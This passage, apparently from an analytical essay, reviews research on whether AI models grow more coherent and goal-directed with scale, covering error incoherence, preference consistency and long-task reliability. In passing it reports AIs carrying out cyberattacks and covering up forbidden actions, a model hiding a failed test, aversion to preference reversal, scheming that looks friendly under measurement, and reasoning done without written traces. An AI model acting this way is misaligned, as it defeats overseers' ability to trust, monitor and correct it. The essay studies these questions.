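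Sohl-Dickstein replied that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings the team had used to study scale, counting his survey as one of them. He accepted that the relationship was complex and claimed only that intelligence does not consistently make errors more repeatable. He considered the link between incoherence and task length extremely robust. He added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to influence how it divides between bias and variance.

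The team revised its wording. A co-author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The ICLR abstract calls the measure "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post, which now describes the measure's relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

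RobertM also complained that the paper all but ruled out a scheming AI by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers did not want. RobertM told another commenter that such an AI could look friendly while people were measuring it. For most of these tests, RobertM's argument is more convincing. A scheming AI has nothing to gain from a wrong answer about chemistry, so its chemistry mistakes would be as scattered as any other model's.

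Another LessWrong critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. A short chain of plausible reasoning might justify only one or two of the answer options, while a longer chain could justify any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more whichever model made them, and the result would reflect a property of the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, so their data cannot rule this out.

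This weakens the claim that long reasoning *causes* unrepeatable errors. It matters less for a forecast, because an AI doing long, difficult work would make such errors whichever explanation is right. The finding was also not a foregone conclusion, contrary to one commenter's suggestion. Hard questions could have produced more repeatable errors, as they do when most students in a class share a misconception.

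The study bears on how long the incoherent phase might last because it gives a reason to doubt that scale alone makes AI reliable on hard tasks. It does not show that larger models have more conflicting goals, because an AI with one fixed goal could still make scattered mistakes in pursuing it. An AI with two conflicting goals could also alternate between them so predictably that every attempt came out the same.

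### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

The best evidence that capability brings coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models' preferences. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers to allow for a habit of picking the first option.

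They then looked for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. If a model chose by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also expressed firmer preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

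Larger models also followed decision theory more closely when outcomes were uncertain. The value they placed on a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far from perfectly consistent but better than smaller models did.

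One result resembles the classical prediction that an AI will protect its goals. When the team described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. But the team found no sign that current models actively resisted such changes.

On this measure, intelligence and coherence are rising together, which is the warning sign Sohl-Dickstein described. If consistent stated preferences are enough for coherence, the largest models of early 2025 were already close to the coherence threshold. Anyone who thinks those models were too weak to affect the fate of the world could then conclude that there will be no pre-coherent phase.

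Some readers thought the preferences were too fragile to support such a conclusion. They pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than the options themselves did. Combining both orders removes this effect from the ranking, but a model acting in the world sees its options in only one order. The questions also came with no other context, so the study didn't show whether a model would rank the outcomes the same way after a long conversation about them or while playing a character.

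### One ranking or several

More recent work suggests that some models switch between rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in different wordings and orders.

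OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random slips around one ranking could occasionally produce such a circle. To check whether slips were the cause, the team used a rule that choices must follow if they come from a single ranking with ordinary noise. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 60% would break the rule without creating a circle, which helps explain how models can have few circular preferences and still not fit one ranking. All seven models broke the rule more than noise would explain, even when the team held the wording and order fixed.

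Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model may have several rankings, each consistent, and switch between them from one answer to the next. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a model uses the ranking A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall pattern of choices is therefore circular, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

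A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the answers better than one with a single ranking. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one for the dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes. The two models differ in more than size, so the study cannot show whether scale reduces the number of rankings. Gemma's results do show that a fairly capable model can be consistent on some subjects but not others.

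If capable agents work this way, their actions in the pre-coherent phase might be competent and purposeful but conflict with each other. An AI drawing on one ranking could spend the morning on a project, then abandon it in the afternoon when it draws on another. However, the authors describe the rankings as a way to predict answers and do not claim to have found separate sets of values inside the models.

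Models are inconsistent about other people's preferences too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. An assistant that relied on such estimates could make conflicting purchases even if its own goals were perfectly consistent.

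### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A consistent preference matters to the classical argument only if the AI acts on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, act on their preferences. They first asked the same kind of preference questions, this time about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving different animals, and adopting different policies. The preferences were highly consistent. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others.

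They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each piece was an entry in a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. A panel of other AI models compared the pieces without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

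The prospect of a favoured outcome made no detectable difference. Pieces written with that prospect won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could do better work, since pieces written after an explicit plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences, as their work got worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no sponsor.

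The experiment is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the outcomes it ranks highest. It does not show that models have no goals, because a model might care about an outcome but doubt that the sponsor exists, or already be doing its best. The drop in quality for harmful causes also suggests that training can give a model aims that affect its work, even if the preference questions do not reveal them.

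This weakens the argument that AI systems have already passed the coherence threshold. Mazeika and colleagues showed that models increasingly describe the world as an agent with a utility function would. The incoherent phase would be over only if models also organised their actions around that function.

### Long tasks and narrow training

Success on long tasks is more direct evidence about how coherently models act. METR found that public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time. These tasks require a model to pursue one objective through many steps and notice when something has gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that software errors became less repeatable as models took more actions, but that result is about failures by older models. Models can fail less often on long tasks even as their failures become more varied.

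An AI that pursues its objective steadily within one task may not pursue the same objective in the next, because a person or another program sets a new one each time. The hospital AI that closed a ward on Monday and reopened it on Tuesday could have worked persistently toward the objective it was given each day.

Developers train models' character to make them consistent *across* tasks, with only partial success. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model might learn to admit uncertainty in conversation but still hide a failed test when writing software.

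A model whose aims vary with its situation is incoherent in the classical sense. Lindsey's report therefore addresses the classical question more directly than the statistics on repeated errors do, though it summarises a team's experience and gives no rate. It is also relevant to the fault-repair model. Developers want consistency and have the tools to train for it, but many of their repairs affect only part of the system.

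*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes training that improved a model's behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples. It helped to train the model on giving advice to people with ethical dilemmas, on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough. The most effective training taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others. If developers can improve these methods, they could shorten the pre-coherent phase without waiting for an AI to repair itself.

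Greater consistency would be welcome only if the character were good. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A cover-up requires some consistency, but that consistency may last only as long as the task, so it does not show that the same AI would keep the secret in a different conversation.

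These cases are also becoming harder to study from the outside, even as it becomes more important to know which goal a model is pursuing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who use written reasoning to infer a model's goal will have less of it to read.

### What would mark the end of the phase

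None of these studies tests whether one AI's choices across many long tasks serve the same goals. Such a test might put a model in charge of several departments of a simulated company for a year and measure how much of its work it later undid. The researchers would also have to vary its instructions, its conversation partners and its apparent chances of being caught, to check whether its goals stay stable when conditions change.

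Such a test would still need a cut-off. Nobody has shown that an AI becomes coherent when 1% of its preferences are circular, or when its error incoherence falls below 0.2. None of the studies relate their scores to the strategic threshold either. They compare models by size, accuracy or length of reasoning, and a model's exam results do not measure whether it could affect the fate of the world.

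The cut-off would also depend on how long a dangerous plan takes. An AI with a 1% chance each hour of losing track of its plan, and no way to recover, would have a 67% chance of completing a 40-hour plan but only about one chance in 23,000 of completing a 1,000-hour plan. If the hourly chance of a lapse fell to 0.1%, its chance of completing the longer plan would rise to 37%. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore end the pre-coherent phase quite suddenly for long plans, years after it had ended for short ones.
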